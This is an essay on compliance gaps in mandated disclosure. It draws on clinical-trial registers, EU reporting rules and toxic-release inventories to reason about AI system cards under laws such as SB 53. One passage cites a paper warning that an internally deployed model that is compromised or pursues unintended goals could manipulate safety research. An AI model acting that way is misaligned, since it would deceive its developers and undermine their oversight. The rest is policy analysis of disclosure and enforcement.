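# Compliance gaps in mandated disclosure and lessons for frontier model system cards

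## What mandated disclosure is, and the ways it falls short

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to the public or to a regulator. Companies with listed shares must give investors audited accounts. Factories in the United States must report the toxic chemicals they release, and food manufacturers must print nutritional content on the packet. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes this kind of duty on companies that train the most powerful AI models. A duty to report does not restrict the conduct being reported, so a factory can comply fully while releasing a great deal of mercury.

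Disclosures under these laws often differ from what the laws require, and that difference is the compliance gap. The gap is hard to measure because outsiders have trouble seeing what an organisation left out. They lack the organisation's knowledge, which is why governments require disclosure in the first place.

### Why governments require disclosure

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, describes the weaknesses of alternatives to disclosure. Experience and word of mouth help little with things people rarely buy, such as open heart surgery. Warranties tend to cover only complete failure and are rare for professional services. Licensing checks inputs such as training but reveals little about results. When disclosure works, it measures every seller in the same way, so buyers can compare them.

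In the account Dranove and Jin follow, American disclosure law begins with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which came after Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* and other exposés of meat packing and patent medicines. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required regular financial statements, and a 1986 emergency planning law created the public inventory of toxic releases. It often takes a scandal to pass such a law, because the benefits are spread thinly over millions of people while the costs fall on a few sellers with strong reason to lobby. The same imbalance can also shape a bill's exemptions and thresholds.

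The case for mandated disclosure in AI rests on what companies had not disclosed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended that developers publish information about their systems and that others be able to check it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

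### The argument that firms would disclose anyway

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that seems to make disclosure laws unnecessary. Suppose five firms sell products worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Buyers know these five values, but only each firm knows which one is its own. If all five stay silent, buyers pay the average, 60. The firm at 100 is then paid less than its product is worth, so it publishes proof of its quality. The average of the remaining four is 50, so the firm at 80 publishes next, which brings the average down to 40. Then the firm at 60 publishes, then the firm at 40, and buyers can work out that the last silent firm's product is worth 20. Economists call this process unravelling. If it ran to the end in real markets, buyers would treat silence as a sign of low quality, and a disclosure law would add costs without telling them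 anything new.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the argument. Quality must lie on a single scale, firms must know their own quality, proving it must cost nothing, and rival firms must not act strategically towards one another. Buyers must be willing to pay for quality, want the same things, know the range of quality on offer, and draw the right conclusion when a firm discloses nothing.

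The cost of proof can stop unravelling early. If publishing costs each of the five firms 25, the firm at 100 still gains by it, and so does the firm at 80, which nets 55 instead of the 50 it would get by staying quiet. The firm at 60 would net 35 by publishing but gets 40 by staying quiet, so it stays quiet along with the two worst firms. Other failures have less to do with money. Cigarette makers all kept quiet about long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the news would have hurt demand for the whole industry.

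A firm may also be unsure what its audience wants to hear. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses this case. AI developers are plausibly in this position. Evidence that a model is very good at breaking into computer networks may impress an investor but alarm a regulator, in which case there is no agreed "best news" from which unravelling could start.

Experiments have tested buyers' inferences more directly than the other weak points. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player has private information and chooses whether to reveal it to another. Informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the players who withheld had, on average, accurate beliefs about how receivers would act. A laboratory game is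 very different from a market with journalists and professional analysts, but the experiment shows that withholding can be a sensible choice.

AI companies have not all moved to full voluntary disclosure either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each and went on selling their products.

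None of this proves that a mandate helps. Dranove and Jin report that, in theory, mandatory disclosure is excessive when cost is the only reason for silence. A mandate can also backfire. Hospitals with public report cards may avoid the sickest patients, and a drug company that must publish every finding on side effects may run fewer studies of them. An AI developer that had to publish every test for dangerous abilities would have the same reason to test less.

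### Six kinds of shortfall

Once a law exists, its results can disappoint in six ways, each shown here with an invented example.

| Shortfall | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | A definition or threshold leaves out information the public might expect | A developer trains a model just below the legal threshold of computing power and owes no report |
| Non-filing | An organisation never submits a required report | A developer releases a covered model and publishes nothing |
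| Lateness | The report arrives after the deadline | A drug company posts results on a trial register two years after they were due |
| Selective reporting | The report leaves out or changes unfavourable items | A developer must report ten safety tests and reports the eight that went well |
| Inaccuracy | The report contains false statements, through error or intent | A plant manager enters pounds in a field meant for kilograms |
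| Non-comparability | Reports on the same matter use different measures or formats | Two developers test for the same danger on different scales |

Non-filing and lateness break the law, but a scope gap never does, because the organisation was not required to disclose anything. Whether the other three are breaches depends on the wording of the rule. If a statute lists the tests a developer must report, leaving two out is a breach; if it requires only "a summary of testing", the developer may be free to choose. Reports usually can't be compared because the legislature did not prescribe a structured form, with fixed fields that every filer must complete in the same way. A regulator can punish a breach, but someone has to rewrite the rule to close a gap in it.

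*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a "specification gap", where the required disclosures cannot serve the law's stated goal, from an "enforcement gap", where nobody makes sure that companies comply. Its example of a specification gap is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. A summary can state whether the data include personal information, but it gives readers little means of checking this. The paper adds a third problem that better compliance would not fix, which is that a full and accurate report may not change anyone's behaviour.

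Thresholds create gaps in scope. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for its most demanding duties at 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations used in training, and SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is above the EU threshold but below SB 53's. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", which seems right, because the alternative is to demand reports from everyone.

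Timing can also create a scope gap, because a duty that begins at public release does not cover a model that the company uses only in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that such models matter because developers use them for AI research, and a model that was compromised or pursued goals its developers did not intend could manipulate safety research.

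A disclosure can be inaccurate without any intent to deceive. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic published a safety report with two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and corrected it sixteen days later (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026, changelog). The company had described a change in how it graded one benchmark but had not yet applied it to the runs behind the published scores. It also corrected the summary, which listed one risk as "low" when the body of the report listed it as "very low". A careful reader could have caught the mismatch in the summary, but only people who knew how Anthropic had run the test could have seen the grading error.

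### Counting against the covered set

The completeness of a set of reports should be measured as a share of the covered set, meaning all the trials, plants, firms, models or incidents that a law requires someone to report on.

Suppose a law covers ten AI models and requires 20 fields of information on each. Developers publish cards for eight of them, and every card has 15 of the 20 fields filled in. Someone who collects the cards and checks them will find 120 fields completed out of 160, or 75%. The law required 200 fields, so the true figure is 60%. In general,

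completeness = (reports filed ÷ reports due) × average share of fields completed,

which here is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The reader with a folder of eight cards has no way to see the problem, because nothing in the folder refers to the other two models. Nor are those two likely to be a random pair. If a developer skipped a card because the results were bad, the eight that remain also make the models look safer than they are.

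Sometimes it is easy to find the total against which to count missing disclosures. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download. They found a card for 498 (99.6%) and safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%). They could count the two missing cards because the site lists every model, whether or not it has a card. Outsiders have no such list of safety incidents inside a company.

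A change in which companies are counted can also look like a change in behaviour. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. In 2024 the index covered 14 companies that had submitted reports. For 2025 Wan and colleagues gathered the information themselves for six companies, including xAI, Midjourney and DeepSeek, and revised the indicators. Some of the fall probably comes from counting companies that had stayed out before, but not all of it, because Meta's score fell by 29 points between the two editions and OpenAI's fell by 14.

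### When withholding pays

A simple condition describes the choice of a firm that cares only about money. Let *p* be the probability that a regulator both detects the withholding and punishes it, *F* the penalty, and *S* what the firm saves by withholding. The firm gains by withholding when

*p* × *F* < *S*.

Suppose a regulator detects one violation in five and punishes a quarter of those it detects. Then *p* is 5%, and the expected cost of a $1 million penalty is $50,000. If disclosing the information would cost the firm $200,000 in lost sales, the firm saves money by withholding it. To make disclosure the cheaper choice, the state would have to raise the penalty above $4 million or raise *p* above 20%.

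The value of *p* varies widely across the six shortfalls and is zero for a scope gap. Anyone who knows what the rule covers and when reports are due can spot a missing or late one. Selective reporting and inaccuracy are much harder to catch because the firm holds the evidence. Shen and colleagues judge it extremely challenging to verify a description of training data from the trained model alone. A firm that takes these differences into account will file on time and keep the report thin, so a high filing rate is weak evidence of good reporting.

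Many firms do not reason this way, or not only this way. A company may fear for its reputation far more than it fears the fine. That fear can lead it to disclose a bad result, because being caught hiding it would be embarrassing, or to hide it, because disclosing it would be embarrassing too. Some firms misread the rules and do not know they must report, and others have nobody with the time or skill to write a report. Many people file because their profession expects it, whatever the odds of being caught. A larger fine does very little about confusion or a shortage of staff, so the remedy for a compliance gap depends on its cause.

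Raising the penalty for withholding information can reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In this model, higher damages or a higher chance of getting caught make the seller disclose less often. The likely reason is that buyers who may receive damages will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses nothing. A fine paid to the state should not have this effect.

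### From model cards to system cards

The documents that AI developers now publish under these laws began as an idea for voluntary disclosure. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), then mostly at Google, proposed that every released model come with a "short (one to two page)" record. They had in mind failures such as commercial face recognition that did not detect darker-skinned women's faces. Their card had nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, ethical considerations and results broken down by group. They wrote sample cards for a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. They expected the cards to help users compare models, and developers to take part because informed customers would be valuable to them. Developers could tailor the sections and did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques.

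That flexibility made cards easy to adopt but also easy to leave partly blank. In a 2024 analysis of many cards, summarised in *MetaGAI* (2026), Liang and colleagues found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

A system card is meant to cover more than a model card. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole product, including its data and safeguards, as well as in the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their main models. Google mostly uses the older name, "model card", and Microsoft calls its equivalents Transparency Notes. There is no common format, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect to confuse anyone comparing products.

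System cards have long exceeded the one-to-two-page limit. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong whose writer admits to skipping parts. About 120 of those pages cover whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends, and others cover its ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic published its next card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, twelve weeks later.

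The people who write these reports work for the company that built the model, chose many of the tests and will sell the model. A bad finding can delay a release or draw a regulator's attention. But a developer that discloses nothing will find it harder to persuade governments and its own board that it is managing risks. These opposing pressures seem to produce middling openness. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle of the 2025 transparency index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but see little to gain from a high one.

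Outside testers could provide a check if they were free to publish their findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 developers. Scores for openness about test results in general ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic scoring highest. All 12 developers scored zero on a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

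## Clinical trial results: US and European registers

Compliance gaps are easiest to see in clinical trials, because outsiders can count the missing reports. A trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for running it, enters the trial in a public register, normally before the results are known. The entry stays there even if the sponsor never reports results. Medical journals offer no such list, since they include only the trials that researchers chose to write up and editors chose to publish.

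Published trials make treatments look more effective than they are. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2014 review of 39 groups of trials. About half the trials had never appeared in a journal, and studies with statistically significant results had 2.8 times the odds of being published. Suppose ten trials test a useless drug and two of them look positive by luck. If journals publish both of those but only three of the other eight, a doctor who reads them all will think the drug worked in two trials out of five.

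### What the American law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's public register. Publishing the results in a journal does not meet this requirement. Sponsors must fill in a structured form with tables for participants, dropouts, outcomes and side effects.

The law covers trials that assign participants to a treatment, involve a product the FDA regulates and have some connection to the United States, such as an American trial site. It excludes feasibility studies of devices and phase 1 trials, which are usually small first tests of safety. Because of this scope gap, a company can abandon a drug after a bad phase 1 trial without having to report any results to the register.

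Results are due one year after the "primary completion date", the day researchers take the last participant's final measurement for the trial's main outcome. If that date is 1 March 2025, the sponsor has until 1 March 2026, even if longer follow-up continues. A sponsor can get a certificate of delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product or the new use being tested. Exceptional circumstances can also justify a delay.

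The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial, but it first sends a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance, which invites the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily. If the FDA checks the register again and confirms a violation, it may issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and the sponsor then has 30 days to act before it risks a fine. A sponsor that ignores the original deadline, waits for a formal notice and then posts its results within 30 days will therefore probably pay nothing. Injunctions and criminal prosecution are also possible, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, can withhold grants.

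Congress left many of the details to the agencies, which took almost ten years to settle them. Their regulation, the Final Rule, came into force in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later.

### Counting before the rules were clear

Until then, anyone who wanted to measure compliance had to guess which trials the law covered. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, used an algorithm that drew on advice from the National Library of Medicine, which runs the register. They identified 13,327 trials that the law was highly likely to cover and that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors had reported results for 13.4% of them within 12 months, and for 38.3% at any time up to September 2013.

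The "highly likely" group included trials that had no duty to report. In a sample the researchers reviewed, these made up 45% of the industry-funded trials, 6% of those with NIH funding and 9% of those with other government or academic funding. The industry figure is probably higher because companies more often test unapproved products, and results from those trials qualify for delayed reporting.

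The error substantially affects the comparison between funders. Duke Health's *Clinical Trial Sponsors Fail to Report Results to Participants, Public*, a release from the researchers' own institution, gives a separate rate for each funder. Sponsors reported 17% of the industry trials in the study on time, but 45% of the industry trials did not have to report. If all the on-time reports came from the 55% that did, the on-time rate for covered trials was 17 ÷ 55, or 31%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each funder. These rates are upper limits, because some of the on-time reports may have come from trials with no duty to report.

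| Funder | Reported within 12 months | Reported by five years | No duty to report (sample) | Ceiling on the true on-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 17.0% | 41.5% | 45% | 31% |
| NIH | 8.1% | 38.9% | 6% | 9% |
| Other government and academic | 5.7% | 27.7% | 9% | 6% |

So counting more accurately which trials the law covered improves industry's record and barely changes everyone else's. Even the corrected figures are poor. But in 2015 a critic could not confidently say that a particular company had broken the law, because the company could plausibly reply that the law did not cover its trial.

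### Compliance once the rules were clear

The Final Rule removed most of that excuse by tying the definition of a covered trial to particular fields on the register, so that a program could apply it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) wrote such a program for *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* and ran it on the whole register as it stood on 16 September 2019.

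The register then held 316,342 trials. The program excluded 294,817 that the rule did not cover, 16,650 whose results were not yet due and 666 with certificates of delay. That left 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%), late for 964 and not at all for 1,523. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018, six months after the first deadlines.

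These numbers probably understate the breaches a little. The register keeps confidential whether a trial is part of an application for a new drug or device, and the researchers excluded any trial whose status depended on this. Mistakes in the register are only a limited problem because the law makes sponsors responsible for their own entries, so a sponsor that never corrects a wrong completion date is liable based on the date it gave.

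In *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, DeVito and Goldacre (2021) used the same method for a second count in January 2021. Results were due for 8,863 trials, of which sponsors had reported 3,499 (39.5%) on time and 6,099 (68.8%) either on time or late. The on-time rate had fallen slightly. The share with any results had risen from 63.8%, but this is weak evidence that sponsors were complying better, because those with older trials had had sixteen more months to report late.

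The follow-up also looked at other duties in the Act, and compliance with most of them was much better:

| Duty | Trials to which it applied | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant | 27,645 | 88.4% |
| Check the entry's accuracy every year | 16,709 | 75.6% |
| Request any delay before results are due | 1,354 | 66.0% |
| Post the protocol and statistical plan with the results | 5,449 | 99.1% |

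The last figure, 99%, counts only trials whose full results had already passed the register's quality checks. Measured against all 8,863 due trials, the rate falls to 62%. Of the 3,414 due trials with no results submitted, just 107 had any documents available. The lesson is still useful, because sponsors who reach the form seem to complete it, and the hard part is getting them to reach it.

The most recent official figure comes from April 2026, when the FDA announced that 29.6% of trials highly likely to be covered had no results on the register. Compared with the 31% without results in 2021, this suggests very slow progress, if any. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results* notes that the agency did not disclose the period it examined. The announcement also gave no figure for how many sponsors met the deadline.

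### Why companies did better than universities

DeVito and colleagues found that in the 2019 data, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjusting for sponsor size, trial phase and other differences. Trials run by the US government had the lowest on-time reporting rate, 31.4%, though there were only 194 of them.

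Monique Anderson, the cardiologist who led the 2015 study, explained in the Duke Health release that many companies had written disclosure policies after critics singled out industry for selective reporting. She said academics may not have known about the law or may have lacked the staff to comply with it.

Sponsor size seems to matter more than sector, judging by the 2021 figures. Companies reported 45.2% of their due trials on time, compared with about 35% for all other sponsors combined. The gap by size was wider. Sponsors with 988 or more trials on the register reported 66.5% on time, while those with eleven or fewer reported 19.4%. A large drug company or cancer institute can pay someone to watch deadlines, which a surgeon running a single trial or a biotech start-up with one product cannot do.

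Large drug companies report results more often than universities do, even though they have more to lose from bad news. This suggests that most missing results are not deliberately hidden. When the FDA announced its 2026 figure, it nonetheless quoted its commissioner, Marty Makary, as saying that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. Some companies surely do suppress results. DeVito and colleagues found that industry sponsors rushed to report as the deadline approached, but that once it had passed, an industry trial was more likely than others to stay unreported. Deliberate silence might explain this better than forgetfulness does, but so might companies having folded or dropped the product.

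### Enforcement up to 2026

The agencies responsible for enforcing the Act first narrowed its scope. Under the Final Rule, sponsors did not have to report results for a trial completed before January 2017 if the product was unapproved at the time, even if the FDA approved it later. Charles Seife, a journalist, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, sued the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA and the NIH. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled in *Seife v. HHS* that the statute did require those results. The decision restored the reporting requirement for almost a decade of trials, including trials of medicines that doctors were by then prescribing. The 2019 and 2021 compliance studies do not count these trials because both cover only trials completed after the Final Rule took effect.

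The FDA was slow to use its powers. DeVito and colleagues found no public record of enforcement under the Final Rule, and they estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. The agency completed its guidance on fines in August 2020 and sent its first formal notice, to Acceleron Pharma, in April 2021. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties listed no fines and eight notices, several of them to small biotech firms and two to individual doctors.

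Pre-Notices are only slightly more common. The FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counts 232 since 2013, or about 18 a year, while the number of trials without results ran well into the thousands. In 2019 the maximum fine was $12,103 a day, or $4.4 million for a year's delay. A fine that large would frighten most sponsors if they expected it to be imposed. In the deterrence condition, *F* was large but *p* was close to zero.

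The FDA's defence is that fines are a last resort. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned it to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored a formal notice. The FDA (2024) replied that it wanted voluntary compliance without legal action, which it called "resource intensive and time-consuming" (quoted in the newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*). This defence has some merit. If 232 first letters led to only eight formal notices, most recipients may well have posted their results when asked, though the FDA may also have let some cases drop. But if the letters work, the FDA has good reason to send many more than 18 a year. Reshma Ramachandran of Yale and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to establish that the agency had not been notifying most sponsors in breach, as reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

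The NIH had a simpler way to enforce reporting, because it could withhold funding. In 2022 the health department's inspector general examined 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 and 2020. Researchers had reported results for 35 trials on time and 12 late, and had not reported any for the other 25. The inspector general found that the NIH had taken little action against researchers who broke the rules and had kept funding new work by people with unreported results.

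On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not cleared the register's quality checks. Most of these institutions had never heard from the FDA on the subject before, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* by TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results. If the letters work, the share of trials with no results should fall noticeably over the following year, and that would be better evidence about reminders than anything the United States has produced so far.

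The FDA has also continued to send individual letters, including to two biotech companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Duchesnay's letter refers to "potential noncompliance", so it appears to be a Pre-Notice, the first step in the enforcement process.

### Europe's simpler rule

The European Union's disclosure duty is broader than the US one and easier to understand. Sponsors must list every trial of a medicine conducted in an EU country since 2004 in the EU Clinical Trials Register. A 2012 guideline also required them to post results there within 12 months of a trial's end, except for phase 1 trials outside the programme for children's medicines. The software for posting results arrived late, so sponsors had until 21 December 2016 to comply. The guideline had no formal means of enforcement.

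In January 2018 Goldacre and colleagues found 7,274 trials on the European register with results due. Sponsors had posted results for 49.5% of them. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1% of their due trials, and non-commercial sponsors, mostly universities and hospitals, for 11.0%, a far wider gap than in the United States.

The European reporting rate also had a weakness, because it excluded trials with no completion date. Of the 11,531 trials that every participating country had marked as finished, 3,392 had no such date, so nobody could tell when their results were due. Excluding them shielded their sponsors from scrutiny, whether or not anyone had left the date out on purpose. Sponsors had posted results for only 22.1% of the otherwise eligible trials in this group. If all of those trials had been due, the overall rate would have been 41%, not 49.5%.

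A new EU regulation came into force in 2022, along with a new register, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). National medicines regulators can now punish sponsors that do not post results. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (Bruckner, 2026) provides the first evidence on compliance. The study, led by TranspariMED founder Till Bruckner, covered the first 234 trials with results due on CTIS. Despite the new legal powers, sponsors had reported only 116 on time. They had reported 20 late and made no substantive results public for 98. These early trials may not be typical of the more than 8,400 on the register, since most of the others were still running or had only recently finished.

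Health Action International and other groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) about the problem in June 2026. In its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network to letter* (2026), the EMA promised email reminders, country-by-country monitoring and, by the end of the year, public counts of trials with results. It left fines to the member states, which it said were considering further measures.

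### Did public pressure raise reporting?

Along with their 2018 study, Goldacre and colleagues launched a public website that listed each sponsor's overdue trials on the European register and ranked sponsors by their reporting rates. The Oxford team built a similar tracker for the United States. In November 2026, the Bennett Institute was still running the US tracker, now titled *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, and gave as its reason that the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance itself.

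British politicians responded to the European figures. In October 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a critical report on missing trial results. Its chair, Norman Lamb, then wrote to universities to demand improvement, and those that did not improve faced a possible public hearing. In 2018 several large British universities had posted results for only a small share of their due trials, but within about three years they had posted most of them.

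The tracker alone is a poor explanation for the improvement, because it ranked universities all over Europe and they did not all improve. Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues (2021) followed major universities and hospitals from January 2018 and found large differences by country (*European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting*). The US also had a public tracker from 2018, yet the on-time rate there was no higher in January 2021 than in September 2019.

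Britain had a tracker, and MPs used it. They could name a university, quote its reporting rate and summon its vice-chancellor. That combination probably caused much of the rise in reporting, which came quickly and in the places under pressure. The proof is incomplete because the committee did not choose at random which universities received letters, and it wrote when attention to the subject was already growing. Universities may have begun hiring staff to report results anyway. Uploading ten years of old results in one push also does not show that a university has learned to report on time.

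By about 2022, medicines regulators in six European countries were directly prompting sponsors whose results were late. TranspariMED called the results of this prompting "remarkably successful", according to RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*, and complained that four other regulators were doing little or nothing. A joint report from Health Action International (2022) urged France, Italy, Spain and Sweden to copy the approach. These judgements come from campaigners who had asked for this policy, so they should carry somewhat less weight. But the EMA also referred in its 2026 letter to earlier measures that had successfully increased posting on the older register.

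The European evidence suggests that a direct request from someone with power over the sponsor improves compliance. DeVito and colleagues argue that compliance will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines, but Britain's universities improved without them. Fines may be necessary for the most stubborn sponsors, although the American record provides no evidence of this because the FDA has never fined anyone under the Act.

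### How prior registration exposes an omission

A sponsor can report on time and still mislead, by choosing which outcomes to report. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes. On each one there is a 5% chance of a "statistically significant" benefit by luck. The chance of at least one such result is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40,

so four useless drugs in ten would have something to boast about. If the researchers publish the lucky outcome as though it had been the point of the trial, a reader of the article cannot tell.

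Registration lets readers compare a trial's published article with what the sponsor planned to measure. At the start, the sponsor must name the primary outcome (the main thing the trial will measure), the secondary outcomes, and when it will measure each. If the register entry names "deaths within one year" as the primary outcome, but the article omits deaths and leads with "hospital visits within three months", anyone with both documents can see the change without an inspector, a leak or access to patient records. Readers could check an AI developer in the same way if it listed its safety tests before running them.

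For six weeks in late 2015, the COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, checked every trial published in five leading medical journals against its register entry or, where available, a protocol written before the trial began. On average, the articles on these 67 trials correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones, and added more than five new outcomes without saying that they were new. Only nine trials had no discrepancies that called for a correction.

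The team wrote to the journal about the other 58. Editors published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and some journals published none. All five journals endorsed reporting guidelines under which authors should declare any change of outcome. The team needed some weeks of reading to detect the problems, but getting the record corrected was far harder because it depended on editors who had already approved the articles.

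COMPare complained about outcome changes that authors had not declared. Changing an outcome can be good science, for instance if a measuring instrument proves unreliable, but an author with a good reason for a change loses little by stating it. Some editors objected that register entries are often vague or out of date, so a mismatch may come from a careless entry and not a misleading article. This is a fair point about individual cases, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial that could be used to check.

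The check works only if registration comes first. In the 2021 figures, sponsors had registered 11.6% of covered trials late, by a median of 111 days. By then, researchers running a short trial may already have an idea of what the data look like. Trials that nobody ever registers are a bigger problem, because they are missing from every compliance study that starts from the register. Since 2005, leading journals have helped to reduce this problem by refusing to publish trials that researchers did not register at the outset. That gives scientists a strong reason to register early, but it has no effect on a company that does not want to publish.

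### Register entries against journal articles

Two studies compared the results forms on trial registers with ordinary journal articles and found that, on the whole, the forms held more information. This matters because a duty to fill in a form would be of little use if the form held less than an article.

In *Timing and completeness of trial results posted at ClinicalTrials.gov and published in journals* (2013), Carolina Riveros and colleagues took a random sample of 600 drug trials with results on the American register. Half had no matching journal article. For 202 trials that had both register results and an article, the researchers checked whether each source fully reported four kinds of information.

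| Information | Complete on the register | Complete in the article |
|---|---|---|
| How many people entered, left and finished the trial | 64% | 48% |
| Results on whether the treatment worked | 79% | 69% |
| Side effects | 73% | 45% |
| Serious side effects | 99% | 63% |

The widest gap was in the reporting of serious side effects, which sponsors have the most reason to keep brief. Register entries probably report them more fully than articles do because the form has a table for them, and an empty table is easy to notice. An article has limited space and follows a narrative, so omitted side effects are less obvious.

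A complete register entry can still be inaccurate. In *Reporting discrepancies between the ClinicalTrials.gov results database and peer-reviewed publications* (2014), Daniel Hartung and colleagues compared 110 trials and found that the primary outcome value differed between the two sources in 22 of them. The number of people with serious side effects differed in 38, and in 33 of those the register had the higher number. Eleven articles did not mention serious side effects that the register recorded, and five stated or implied that there had been none. The study could not establish which source was correct in each case. But random errors would go in both directions about equally, and the side-effect discrepancies mostly made the treatment look safer in the journal.

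Both studies covered only sponsors that had posted results, so they do not show how the others would have filled in the form. They also concern a register whose staff check each submission and return those with problems. In CTIS, by contrast, sponsors upload their summaries as PDF files, and Bruckner's team found 47 supposed results documents that lacked data on some primary outcomes, did not state how many people had taken part, or both. In some cases the team could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Other sponsors had blacked out the data, according to Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026).

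A count of uploaded files would include all of these as reports. The EMA plans to replace the PDFs with structured numerical fields but has not announced a date or said whether anyone will check what sponsors enter.

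## Self-reported pollution: the Toxics Release Inventory and methane

For decades, American factories have reported their toxic releases in numerical fields like those the EMA plans for drug trials. The reports go into the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The fixed fields do not guarantee accurate numbers, because most of the figures are the plants' own estimates.

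### Who must report, and where the numbers come from

A plant must report if it belongs to a listed industry, such as manufacturing or metal mining, has at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of a listed chemical. EPA's *2019 TRI National Analysis* (2021) gives the threshold for most chemicals as 25,000 pounds a year if the plant makes or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds if the plant uses it in another way, for example as a cleaning solvent. By 1 July the plant must report how much of the chemical it released to air, water and land in the previous calendar year.

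The reporting thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant handles, not how much it releases. A plant that processes 30,000 pounds and releases none has to file a form, while one that uses 9,900 pounds of solvent and lets it all evaporate does not. This gap can matter locally. In *GIS Modeling of Air Toxics Releases from TRI-Reporting and Non-TRI-Reporting Facilities*, Dolinoy and Miranda (2004) modelled one industry in Durham County, North Carolina, and found that adding the plants that did not report significantly changed the estimates of how much pollution there was and where it went.

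Congress let plants report their releases using monitoring data they already have or a reasonable estimate, without requiring new measurements. Many rely on emission factors, which are average rates of release for a type of process. If the factor for a coating process is 2 pounds of vapour for every 100 pounds of solvent, a plant that used 50,000 pounds of solvent reports a release of 1,000 pounds. It would report the same figure even if a broken filter had let more vapour escape. The news organisation ProPublica notes that in 2006 the EPA's inspector general found that emission factors had "significantly underestimated" pollution from several industries. The EPA has since warned that companies should use many of the factors only as a last resort.

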